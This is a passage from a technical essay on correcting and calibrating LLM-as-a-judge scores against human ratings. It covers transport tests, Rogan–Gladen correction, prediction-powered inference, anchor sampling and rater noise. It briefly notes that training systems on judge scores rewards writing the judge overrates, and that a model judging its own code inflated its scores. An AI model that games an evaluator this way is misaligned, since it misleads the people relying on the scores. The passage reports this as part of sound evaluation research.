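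Adding the task as a predictor solves this problem for tasks in the anchor set, but the team needs new human ratings for a new task. Rescoring stored answers can still help find the cause of a change. If the judge gives them the same scores as before, the change must come from the prompts, the systems or people's standards.

### New systems with the same prompts and judge

A fitted correction can also fail when only the evaluated system changes, because a new system may answer the same prompts differently. Suppose a judge rewards a confident tone. Its scores will be useful if the systems in the anchor set sound confident mainly when they are right. But a new system that always sounds confident will get high scores for its wrong answers too.

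Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a judge's accuracy depends on which system it is judging. Judges marked exam answers as right or wrong. Each judge's score was the share of right answers it accepted plus the share of wrong answers it rejected, minus 1, so a judge that guesses scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when judging Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions, the difference was smaller (0.52 against 0.40) and could have been due to chance.

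Fiedler studied a correction based on these error rates. If a judge accepts a share *q*₁ of right answers and rejects a share *q*₀ of wrong ones, then

share of right answers = (share accepted + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1).

This formula assumes that the error rates are the same for every system. A recalibration map instead assumes that the share of correct answers among those accepted, and among those rejected, is the same for every system. Three invented systems show that these assumptions fail in different situations. Both corrections are fitted to system A.

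| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Right answers the judge accepts | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers the judge rejects | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All answers the judge accepts | 70% | 68% | 85% |
| Estimate from the error-rate formula | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Estimate from the recalibration map | 60% | 59% | 69% |

If system B is better than A but the judge penalizes its style and rejects more of its right answers, both corrections can rank B below A. The error-rate formula also makes the gap larger than in the raw scores. It divides any mismatch by *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1, which enlarges the mismatch most when the judge is weak. In Fiedler's biology data, applying the same correction to two systems gave a confident but wrong result about which was better.

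The judge has the same error rates on system C as on system A, so the error-rate formula gives the correct accuracy for C. The recalibration map underestimates it by 21 percentage points. On system A, 77% of accepted answers and 20% of rejected ones were right, so the map uses 0.77 and 0.20 for every system. But C is right more often than A, so both figures are too low for C. A recalibration map can therefore be wrong about a new system simply because that system is much better or worse than those in the anchor set.

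*Causal Judge Evaluation* reports a test that confirms this. The researchers used pairwise comparisons in which answer A won about half the time, and varied A's share of wins in the data used for fitting. When that share was 30% or 70%, their recalibration map was off by 0.14, while the error-rate formula stayed within 0.007. The formula was less accurate than the map when A's share was the same in both sets of data.

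The same error may affect GPT-5.1's mark in the Johannesburg study. If GPT-5.1 is better than the mix of models whose diagnoses the specialists scored, its corrected mark is probably too low.

### The transport condition and its test

A correction fitted to some systems gives the right average for a new one if

E_new[*H* − *g*(*J*, *X*)] = 0,

where, as before, *H* is the reference judgment and *g*(*J*, *X*) the corrected score. The average is over the new system's answers. This is the *transport condition*. It follows directly from the definition of the system's true average, since

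E_new[*H*] = E_new[*g*(*J*, *X*)] + E_new[*H* − *g*(*J*, *X*)].

The last term equals the error in the corrected average. In the example above, that error is 11 percentage points for B and 21 for C.

A team can test this condition by collecting reference judgments on a random sample of the new system's answers. It subtracts each answer's corrected score from its reference judgment, then averages the differences. *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends about 50 to 200 judgments per system. If the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain, the correction does not hold for that system.

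Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, and their average over 100 answers is −0.06. The standard error is 0.2/√100 = 0.02, so the average is three standard errors below zero and the system fails. With only 25 answers, the same average would be 1.5 standard errors below zero and the system would pass, so a small test can miss an error large enough to matter.

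The sample used to check a correction has to be new, because an isotonic map or a straight line always passes on the anchor set it was fitted to. It also has to be random, since answers chosen for disagreement, like many of the Johannesburg cases, may have unusual errors that make a good map fail the check.

The map can rank systems correctly even when its estimates of their averages are wrong. If it overestimates two systems' averages by the same amount, the difference between them is still correct. The ranking can be wrong when the errors differ by more than the true averages do, so comparing two similar systems needs a stricter check than comparing a good system with a bad one.

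### A trial with five systems

The main experiment in *Causal Judge Evaluation* used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five systems answered all of them:

- **Base:** Llama 3.3 70B with a standard instruction
- **Clone:** the same model and instruction with a different random seed
- **Modified prompt:** the same model with a different instruction
- **Premium:** the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- **Unhelpful:** a system told to give poor, confusing answers

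GPT-5 supplied the reference judgments, and GPT-4.1-nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much, was the judge. The researchers fitted the map to the base system's answers and applied it to all five systems' answers. Their recommended version combines the judge's score and the answer's length into one number, then fits an isotonic curve from that number to the reference score.

This method put 94.4% of pairs of systems in the right order, averaged over different numbers of prompts and reference judgments. With about 5,000 prompts and reference judgments for 5% of them, it ordered 99% of pairs correctly. Raw judge scores ordered 90.9% correctly on average, and isotonic regression without length ordered 91.8% correctly, so most of the improvement came from using length.

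Correction helped much more with the averages themselves. For the four systems other than the unhelpful one, it cut the typical error by 72%, from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without correction, the 95% confidence intervals never contained the reference average.

The ranking figures are hard to interpret because there were only ten pairs of systems. Four of them include the unhelpful system, which was easy to place last. Another compares the base system with its clone, so any difference between them is due to chance. The published average does not show how the method did on the remaining five pairs, which are the real test.

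The clone, modified-prompt and premium systems all passed the transport test. The unhelpful system failed because its corrected judge scores were far too high, averaging 0.31 above its GPT-5 scores. It still ranked last, with a corrected average of about 0.48 compared with roughly 0.75 for the others.

The researchers attribute this to the judge's bias towards certain styles of answer. But part of the error probably arose simply because the map was fitted to a good system. It would overestimate a much worse one even if the judge treated both alike, just as it underestimated system C. The good system would also have produced few bad answers, leaving little data for fitting the map at very low judge scores. We can't tell from the size of the shift alone how much each cause contributed.

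The three passes also offer limited reassurance, because two of the systems used the same model as the base system and the third came from the same family. None came from another developer, although most users of a judge want to compare systems across developers. Because the reference was GPT-5, the study shows that a cheap judge can be corrected towards an expensive one, which may itself disagree with people.

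In a smaller experiment on programming tasks, the correction failed even without a deliberately bad system. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, the corrected scores were too high by 0.065 on average. The researchers conclude that nobody should use a model to judge itself without running the transport test.

When a system fails, they advise refitting the map with judgments of that system's answers or reporting no average for it. A team could also add the average difference to the corrected average, which for the unhelpful system means subtracting 0.31. This fixes the average but leaves the scores of individual answers wrong.

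### What a pass can hide

A system can pass because opposite errors cancel. Suppose half of a new system's answers get a corrected score of 2.5 and half get 4. People rate the first group 2 on average and the second 4.5. The differences are −0.5 and +0.5, so they average zero and the system passes. But the map scores the weak answers too high and the strong ones too low, so the team would underestimate how often the system gives very poor answers.

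The pass also depends on the mix of answers. If harder prompts later put 80% of the answers in the weak group, the average difference becomes 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.3, even though the system and the judge haven't changed.

To find such errors, *Causal Judge Evaluation* suggests splitting the answers into ten groups by score and checking the average difference in each. With 200 reference judgments, each group would have only 20. Using the example's standard deviation of 0.2, each group's average would have a standard error of about 0.045, compared with 0.014 for the whole sample. Ten checks also produce more false alarms than one. Three to five larger groups, or groups based on a feature the team already suspects, such as length or topic, may be more practical.

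### How far the weather comparison goes

A new judge version is easier to handle than a new weather model. Weather centres need a great deal of computing time to rerun decades of forecasts, but a team can run a new judge on a few hundred stored answers in minutes. The human ratings remain valid because the answers have not changed. Teams should therefore store the full text of every anchor answer along with its rating. A team can also keep using an old judge, but if it is a commercial model, only for as long as the provider offers it.

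Rerunning the judge does not help with answers that no past system has produced. Weather forecasters have a similar problem with extreme events. Hamill and colleagues looked for past forecasts similar to those for a December 1996 storm on the American West Coast. At two of the three places they examined, the model predicted record rain, and even 25 years of reruns contained no close match. The nearest matches still moved the forecast in the right direction, because the model's usual local errors also applied to heavier rain.

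A judge's past errors may predict its future errors less reliably than a weather model's do. The atmosphere does not change in response to forecasts, but developers can change how a system writes, and training it on judge scores rewards writing that the judge overrates. Such answers can appear with every release, so they are far more common than record storms.

For new systems, the Canadian method is more useful than reruns. A team can keep its old anchor set, add ratings of the new system's answers and give those ratings extra weight. At first the blended map will correct only part of the error. If people rate the new system's answers one point lower than the old map predicts at every score, and the new ratings have 19% of the weight, the blended map will come down by only about 0.2 points. The team should therefore run the transport test on fresh ratings of the new system alone.

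## How many reference judgments are needed and how certain the corrected result is

Many decisions depend on a system's average quality. A company choosing between two versions of a chatbot, for example, wants to know what share of each version's answers are good. An anchor set of a few hundred answers can be enough to estimate this, but the margin of error is often much wider than you would expect from the number of judge scores.

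### Correcting a pass rate

The error-rate formula that Fiedler studied comes from medical statistics. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. As before, *q*₁ is the share of good answers the judge accepts and *q*₀ the share of bad ones it rejects. If a share *θ* of a system's answers are good, the share the judge accepts is

*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*) = (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)*θ* + (1 − *q*₀).

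Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones. If half the answers are good, the judge accepts 0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 60% of all answers. The formula recovers the true share of good answers, (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%.

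| Answers that are good | 20% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 42% | 60% | 75% | 84% |

The judge overstates quality when true quality is below 75% and understates it when true quality is above 75%. At exactly 75%, it wrongly accepts 7.5% of all answers and wrongly rejects another 7.5%, so the errors cancel. It also shrinks every difference between systems to 60% of its true size.

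The correction undoes this shrinkage by dividing by *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses. For a judge that accepts 60% of good answers and rejects 50% of bad ones, the divisor is 0.1, so a chance error of 2 percentage points in the acceptance rate becomes 20 points in the result. The formula can return a share below 0% or above 100%.

### Two sources of uncertainty

A corrected pass rate is uncertain because the evaluated answers are only a sample, and because the team has estimated the judge's error rates from a limited anchor set. With *n* evaluated answers and an anchor set of *m*₁ good and *m*₀ bad answers, the variance of the estimate is approximately

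[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ ] / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)².

The first term comes from the evaluated answers and the other two from the anchor set. For the judge above, with 1,000 evaluated answers and 100 anchors of each kind, the 95% margin is about ±10 percentage points. Unlimited judge verdicts would reduce it only to ±9. An interval that ignores the judge's errors would run from 57% to 63%, which excludes the true value of 50%.

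Lee and colleagues build their intervals from this formula, with small adjustments for limited samples. They tested the intervals on Chatbot Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random 10% of the votes as anchors. Over 100 random splits, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. The intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, which is too wide to separate most competing models.

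Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 anchors give an interval shorter than 0.1 when this judge accepts 30% of answers. This case is easy because the judge would accept 30% even if every answer were bad, so the estimated share of good answers is zero and the interval can extend only upward. If half the answers are good, the variance formula implies that the same length takes about 640 anchors, even with unlimited judge verdicts. People could get the same precision without a judge by rating about 385 random answers.

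Lee and colleagues work out when the correction works better than using the same human ratings to evaluate the system directly. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, its accuracy must exceed about 85% for the correction to work better. Even at 90% accuracy, the correction works better only if between 17% and 83% of the answers are good.

They also show how to divide the anchors between good and bad answers. For a fairly accurate judge, the best ratio is approximately

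*m*₀/*m*₁ = (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)].

If 90% of the answers are good, the example judge accepts 84% of all answers, and the rule gives a split of about 50 bad and 150 good anchors out of 200. This split reduces the variance from the anchor set by about 30% compared with an equal split, because the error rate on good answers now matters most. But a random sample, with about 20 bad and 180 good answers, would do about as well as the recommended split. A team cannot know which answers are bad before people rate them, so finding 50 would take about 500 ratings. The rule is most useful when a team already has many rated answers to run the judge on.

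### Adding the average residual

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the anchor set only to estimate the evaluator's error rates. If the anchors are a random sample of the system's answers, the share of anchors that are good is also evidence about the system, but the correction doesn't use it.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the judge's average score on the unrated answers and adds the average residual on the anchors, which are the answers people have rated. Each residual is the human rating minus the judge's score. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of 1,000 unrated answers. Among 200 anchors, it accepts 62% and people approve 51%. The average residual is −11 percentage points, so the estimated human approval rate is 60% − 11% = 49%.

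The same estimate can be written as 51% + (60% − 62%). The judge liked the anchors slightly more than the other answers, which suggests that the anchors were slightly better than usual, so the method lowers the human average by 2 points. That adjustment is too large for a judge this noisy. A tuned version multiplies it by a factor *λ*:

estimate = human average on anchors + *λ* × (judge's average on unrated answers − judge's average on anchors).

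As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, any fixed *λ* gives an unbiased estimate, however biased the judge is. The most precise choice is

*λ* = *n*/(*n* + *m*) × Cov(*H*, *J*)/Var(*J*),

where *n* is the number of unrated answers and *m* the number of anchors. For the example judge, *λ* is about 0.52 and the estimate is 50%. The table compares the methods for this judge when half the answers are good.

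| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Raw judge, 1,000 verdicts | ±3.0, but around 60% |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.3 |
| 200 human ratings alone | ±6.9 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | ±6.8 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | ±5.7 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples Rogan–Gladen has a higher variance than even the untuned version for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. It also shows that for yes-or-no verdicts, no method that uses the same information is more precise than the tuned version.

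For scores on a scale, a recalibration map can do better than a single factor. The estimate becomes the average corrected score over all the answers plus the average anchor residual, measured against the corrected score. An isotonic curve leaves an average residual of exactly zero on its own anchors, so the team must calculate each residual with a map fitted to other anchors. For example, it can split the anchors into five groups and calculate each group's residuals with a map fitted to the other four. The residual term then corrects the average even if the map has the wrong shape, and a better map only narrows the interval.

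Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because, unlike the residual method, it still works when the share of good answers in the anchor set differs from the share in the answers being evaluated, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. A team that can collect new ratings should therefore use residuals, while one with only an old anchor set may have to use Rogan–Gladen and accept its wide intervals. *Causal Judge Evaluation* compared the two approaches on about 10,000 Chatbot Arena pairs. Both gave reliable 95% intervals, but the margin was ±0.015 with a recalibration map and ±0.135 with Rogan–Gladen.

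Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rival models. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and gave each method a random 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49 per pair of models. The raw judge's 90% intervals contained the true win rate almost always for some combinations of judge and rival, but never for others. Rogan–Gladen's intervals always contained it, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The tuned method's intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true win rate about 90% of the time, as they should.

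The study does not compare these intervals with ones from the human votes alone. The usual formula gives a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide for 41 to 49 votes, so the judges apparently added no precision. The theoretical guarantee that the tuned method does no worse than human ratings alone holds only for large samples, and these judges were weak. For one rival model, Qwen3-235B, the divisor *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1 was only 0.14 for both judges.

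### Intervals that include the map's uncertainty

If the people who rate 50 anchors happen to see unusually good answers at some judge scores, the fitted map will be too high there, and so will every corrected score that depends on it. Scoring thousands more answers with the judge does not average this error out, so an interval that treats the map as exact will be too narrow.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* measured how much this matters in its trial with GPT-5 as the reference. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the GPT-5 average, excluding the deliberately unhelpful system.

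| Treatment of the map | Intervals that contain the reference average |
|---|---|
| No map, raw judge scores | 0% |
| Map treated as exact | 15–52% |
| Variance of the map added | 70–89% |
| Map refitted in each resample, residual added | 93–99% |

The third method leaves out one group of anchors at a time, refits the map, and adds the resulting variation to the variance from the evaluated answers. The last method draws prompts at random with replacement, refits the map to the anchors among them, and adds the average residual to the average corrected score. It repeats this 2,000 times and takes the interval from the spread of the results. Because it draws whole prompts, it keeps answers to the same prompt together. All these calculations take little computation compared with generating and scoring the answers.

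When only 5% of 1,000 prompts had reference judgments, the map's share of the variance was about 90% according to one chart and over half according to the text. The researchers recommend collecting more reference judgments when this share is above 50% and scoring more prompts when it is below 20%. They found that a fixed number of reference judgments is more useful when more prompts are scored.

### How many human ratings a judge can save

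Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns these results into a way to plan a study. Suppose a team would need *m*\* human ratings without a judge. If the judge scores *n* answers and people rate a random *m* of them, the precision is the same when

1/*m*\* = *ρ*²/*n* + (1 − *ρ*²)/*m*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between the human rating and the best prediction of it from the judge's score. However many answers the judge scores, *m* cannot fall below *m*\*(1 − *ρ*²). The table applies the formula to a study that would otherwise need 200 ratings, enough for a margin of about ±7 percentage points on an approval rate of 50%.

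| Correlation with human ratings | Ratings needed with 2,000 judge scores | Minimum with unlimited judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 184 | 182 |
| 0.5 | 154 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 108 | 102 |
| 0.8 | 77 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 42 | 38 |

The 17-method comparison found a median rank correlation of about 0.5, at which using a judge reduces the number of human ratings needed by roughly a quarter. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63), at which each human rating is as informative as about 1.5 ratings without the judge. Judges often fall short of this. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that on one set of 5,360 comparisons, tuned prediction-powered inference was only marginally better than human ratings alone, because the judge's preferences correlated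 weakly with people's.

Planning requires an estimate of the correlation from a pilot study, and a small pilot can be misleading. Kim's example assumes a squared correlation of 0.7, for which 65 ratings and 2,000 judge scores are as good as 200 ratings. If the true figure is 0.5, the same data are only as good as about 126 ratings.

The formula also shows how to divide a budget. If a judge score costs *c*_J and a human rating costs *c*_H, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to have people rate a share

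*m*/*n* = √[ (1 − *ρ*²)/*ρ*² × *c*_J/*c*_H ]

of the answers. With a squared correlation of 0.5 and human ratings 100 times as expensive as judge scores, people should rate one answer in ten.

The savings in human labels are smallest for the newest and strongest systems. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. The proof applies to right-or-wrong verdicts and randomly sampled labels.

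Suppose 90% of a system's answers are right and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. At best, the judge rejects every wrong answer and makes all its mistakes on right ones. It then rejects 20% of the answers, and half of those rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the correct labels is 0.44, so the team still needs at least 56% of the labels it would need without the judge.

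High agreement may not reduce the number of reference judgments needed. When 90% of answers are correct, a judge that ignores the answers and accepts 90% of them at random agrees with the true labels 82% of the time. Its average is also exactly right, but its verdicts don't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A team should therefore report the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels as well as the agreement rate.

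Dorner and colleagues tested AI judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The judges' yes-or-no verdicts more than halved the number of labels needed only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On a test of chatbot answers with GPT-4 as the judge, the reduction never reached half. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but still did not halve the number of labels when the judge was weaker than the system it judged. The models date from 2024, but the proof does not depend on which models a team uses.

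The limit assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Checking a program against tests, or a diagnosis against a specialist's answer, is often easier than producing the program or diagnosis. A judge can then be much more accurate than the system it evaluates and save more reference judgments.

The limit from Dorner and colleagues applies when a team wants a guaranteed unbiased average for each system and cannot assume that an old map still holds. *Causal Judge Evaluation* seems to conflict with the results above because it reports ordering 99% of pairs of systems correctly at one-fourteenth of the cost of full labelling. However, that trial used one system's map for all five, which relies on the transport condition, and the reported cost excludes the extra judgments needed to test that condition. Ranking systems that differ clearly also requires less precision than 5,000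 labels would provide.

Comparing two systems takes more ratings than measuring one. If two averages are independent and each has a margin of error of ±5.7 points, their difference has a margin of ±8.1. Having people rate both systems' answers to the same prompts usually narrows that margin, because hard prompts tend to lower both scores.

### A line or a neural flow

The choice of map also affects how many anchors a team needs. In the comparison mentioned earlier, Morandi tested a Bayesian straight line against a neural flow, a network that moves each score in small steps to its corrected value and can follow almost any curve. The table gives the results on 200 held-out items, with scores from 1 to 5.

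| Correction | Anchors | Error in the average | Average error per item | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Bayesian line | 100 | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Bayesian line | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Neural flow | 100 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Neural flow | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

Adding anchors soon stops improving the line because only its slope and intercept need to be fitted. Morandi puts that point at 30 to 50 anchors and recommends the line for small anchor sets and the flow for sets of 1,000 or more.

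The evidence for switching methods is weak. Morandi repeated the test of the line 50 times with new random draws but ran the flow only once at each size. With 100 anchors, the line's distance between distributions averaged 0.060 over the 50 repeats, about the same as the flow's 0.058, so the gap between the two in the table was probably luck. Morandi also simulated the judge, deliberately bending its scores so that no straight line could fit them, and used GPT-4's ratings in place of human ones.

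The number of anchors makes little difference to the estimate of a system's average. Over the 50 repeats, the line's error in the average had a standard deviation of 0.043 with 100 anchors and 0.034 with 1,500. The 200 test items alone would produce an error of about 0.034, so the extra 1,400 anchors removed most of the error the line added, which was already small.

Morandi also describes a version for teams with many scoring guides, which uses information from the other guides when a guide has only five anchors. The experiment used a single guide, so it did not test this version.

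### Choosing the anchors

The safest anchor set is a random sample of the answers the team wants to evaluate. Sending people the disputed answers instead can badly bias the calibration map, though teams are often tempted to do so because those answers seem most informative.

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 answers a 4. A second judge agrees on 800 of them and disagrees on the other 200. People would rate the first group 4 on average and the second group 2, so the correct value for a judge score of 4 is 3.6. If people rate only the disputed answers, the correction turns a 4 into a 2. If they rate 40 answers from each group, it turns a 4 into a 3.

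The team can repair the second design by weighting each rating by the inverse of its chance of selection. It rated one in five disputed answers and one in twenty of the others, so the weights are 5 and 20, and the weighted average is 3.6. The residual-corrected average needs the same weights:

estimate = (1/*n*) × [ sum of all corrected scores + sum over anchors of (*H* − corrected score)/*π* ],

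where *π* is the anchor's chance of selection and *n* counts all the answers, including the anchors. The team must record these chances when it draws the sample. No weighting can repair the first design, because undisputed answers had no chance of selection.

Choosing anchors by the judge's score alone is less risky. A team can ask people to rate extra answers to which the judge gave a rare score, such as a 5, without biasing an isotonic map, because this changes the number of ratings at that score but not their expected average. A straight line is more easily biased, because if the true relationship is curved, extra anchors at one end tilt the line to fit that end. With either method, the average residual needs to be weighted to account for the extra anchors.

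Weighted sampling reduces the number of human ratings needed when the judge is much better on some kinds of answers than on others. Kim considers two groups of 500 answers, where the squared correlations between the judge's scores and human ratings are 0.8 and 0.3. To match the precision of 200 human ratings used alone, the best design needs human ratings for 33 answers from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total, compared with about 101 if both groups are sampled at the same rate. The saving reached 13% in Kim's most favourable case but was barely 2% when the correlations were closer, so many teams may prefer a simple random sample.

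A team should also decide in advance how many answers people will rate. If it checks the results after each batch and stops once one system looks better, the usual 95% interval is no longer valid. With five equally spaced checks, the chance of declaring a difference between two equal systems rises from 5% to about 14%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid whenever the team stops, and uses the judge's scores to choose which answers people rate next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) addresses a similar problem in rankings, where earlier votes determine which pair of models people compare next. Most earlier prediction-powered methods assume that previous results do not affect which items are chosen.

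## Random error and disagreement in reference judgments

The corrections described so far treat people's verdicts as correct, but raters misread answers, lose concentration and apply the same scoring guide differently. Some of these errors only increase the number of ratings needed to fit a recalibration map. Others distort the map, and collecting more ratings of the same kind will not correct it.

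### How rating errors change the map

Suppose a rating is the answer's true quality plus an error, *H* = *Q* + *e*. If the errors average zero at every judge score, the average rating at each score equals the average quality, and isotonic regression still finds the right curve, given enough data. However, the team needs more ratings because of the errors. If quality has a variance of 1 among answers with the same judge score, and the errors also have a variance of 1, the team needs twice as many ratings to estimate the average at that score as precisely as it could without the errors.

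Errors cannot average out to zero at the ends of a 1-to-5 scale. A rater who misjudges an answer that deserves a 5 can only rate it too low, and one who misjudges an answer that deserves a 1 can only rate it too high. Noise therefore pulls both ends of the curve towards the middle.

With yes-or-no labels, this pull affects almost the whole curve. If raters give the wrong verdict on a random share *ε* of answers, and a share *p* of the answers at some judge score are good, the approval rate at that score is

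(1 − 2*ε*)*p* + *ε*.

With 10% of labels flipped, a true 0.90 appears as 0.82. Thousands more labels would only pin down the 0.82 more exactly.

The error rate may also depend on whether the answer is good. If raters approve a share *r*₁ of good answers and *r*₀ of bad ones, the approval rate is *r*₁*p* + *r*₀(1 − *p*). The table compares raters whose judgments flip at random with raters who overlook faults, approving 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones.

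| Answers that are good | Approval rate with 10% random flips | Approval rate when raters overlook faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 74% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 87.5% |

Raters who overlook faults barely change the top of this curve but nearly triple the approval rate at the bottom, where a team would look for dangerous answers. The approval rate still rises with the share of good answers, so the map still ranks answers in the right order.

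Labels can be too noisy to fit a useful recalibration map. *LWCal* (2026) tested corrections for classifiers of tabular data after corrupting between 10% and 40% of the labels used to fit the corrections. Its own method, which weights the labels, worked best at 10% to 30%. At 40%, leaving the classifier uncorrected gave the lowest log loss. Flipping 40% of yes-or-no labels makes a true probability of 0.90 appear as 0.58, so even a map that fit such labels perfectly would be nearly flat.

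Quantile matching copies rater noise, so it can spread scores much too widely. If quality and rater error each have a variance of 1, human ratings have a variance of 2, and their standard deviation is 1.41 times that of quality. If a judge measured quality perfectly, matching would stretch its scores by 41%. Averaging three independent ratings per answer would reduce the stretch to 15%, and averaging ten would reduce it to 5%.

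### Why a good judge can look poor

Noisy labels also distort measurements of a judge's calibration. Suppose a judge gives a set of answers a 0.9 probability of being good, and 90% of them are good. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, a reliability diagram will show about 82% of the answers as good, and the judge will look overconfident. Recalibrating it to these labels would improve its predictions of what raters will say but make its estimates of quality less accurate.

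Noise lowers apparent discrimination too. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a judge scores a random good answer above a random bad one, counting ties as half. A formula in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) implies that

observed AUC − ½ = (*θ* − *θ*′) × (true AUC − ½),

where *θ* is the share of truly good answers among those labelled good, and *θ*′ the share of truly good answers among those labelled bad. Suppose a judge has a true AUC of 0.90 and raters flip 10% of labels. If half the answers are good, the observed AUC is 0.82. If 90% are good, half of the answers labelled bad are in fact good, and the observed AUC falls to 0.70. The same judge, checked by the same raters, therefore looks much weaker on a stronger system.

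Label noise also limits agreement. If a rater errs on 10% of answers, a perfect judge agrees with that rater on only 90%. Two such raters agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% if their errors are independent. For ratings on a scale, the highest expected correlation between a judge and one rater is the square root of the correlation between two raters. In the Johannesburg study, the two sets of panels had a rank correlation of 0.40, which puts this limit at roughly 0.63. The jury's correlation of 0.68 was above that limit, probably because the 0.40 came from only 30 diagnoses.

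Researchers therefore often compare how well a judge agrees with people to how well people agree with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour by AI models, used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Its judge had a kappa of 0.71 with six annotators, within 0.05 of the annotators' kappa with one another. This suggests the judge is about as accurate as one annotator, if their errors are independent.

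In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison into a statistical test. They repeatedly draw three human labels per item, replace one with the judge's, and check whether disagreement rises by more than 10%. Of 201 judge-dataset combinations, 35% passed, and 47% passed when each judge used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test. But a judge can pass by matching the majority of raters while disagreeing with a minority.

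### Forecasts scored against faulty observations

Weather forecasters have the same difficulty when they check forecasts of aircraft icing against pilots' reports, or of tornadoes against what spotters saw. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) shows that when observations contain errors, standard scores favour good forecasts of the observation over good forecasts of the truth.

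Suppose 90% of a group of answers are good, but each answer's label has a 10% chance of being flipped at random. One judge gives every answer a 0.90 probability of being good, and another gives every answer 0.82.

| Judge's probability | Brier score against the truth | Brier score against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.154 |
| 0.82 | 0.096 | 0.148 |

The less accurate judge scores better against the noisy labels. Ferro also warns that scores can hide real changes in performance if the quality of observations varies over time. Similarly, a team that hires more careful raters may see its judge's score improve although the judge has not changed.

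Ferro proposes error-corrected scores, whose average equals the score against the truth. For yes-or-no labels, they follow from the matrix of flip probabilities, whose inverse *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) gives. Let *S*₁ be the judge's Brier score on an answer if it is good, and *S*₀ if it is bad. With 10% random flips, the corrected score is

- (0.9*S*₁ − 0.1*S*₀)/0.8 if the rater approved the answer
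- (0.9*S*₀ − 0.1*S*₁)/0.8 if the rater rejected it.

For the judge that outputs 0.90, these are −0.09 and 0.91. Raters approve 82% of the answers, so the average is 0.82 × (−0.09) + 0.18 × 0.91 = 0.09, which equals the judge's score against the truth. A negative Brier score for a single answer is meaningless, so only averages over many answers are useful.

The method requires the error rates of the observations, which *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* estimates from gold-standard data or expert opinion. Workshop slides from ECMWF (2007), the European weather centre, describe adding the observation error to the forecasts instead. Unlike correcting the observations, this blurs a forecast's distinctions between yes and no. When recalibrating an AI judge, a team should leave the noise in if it wants to predict the next user's verdict, and remove it if it wants to measure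 quality.

### Disagreement that is not error

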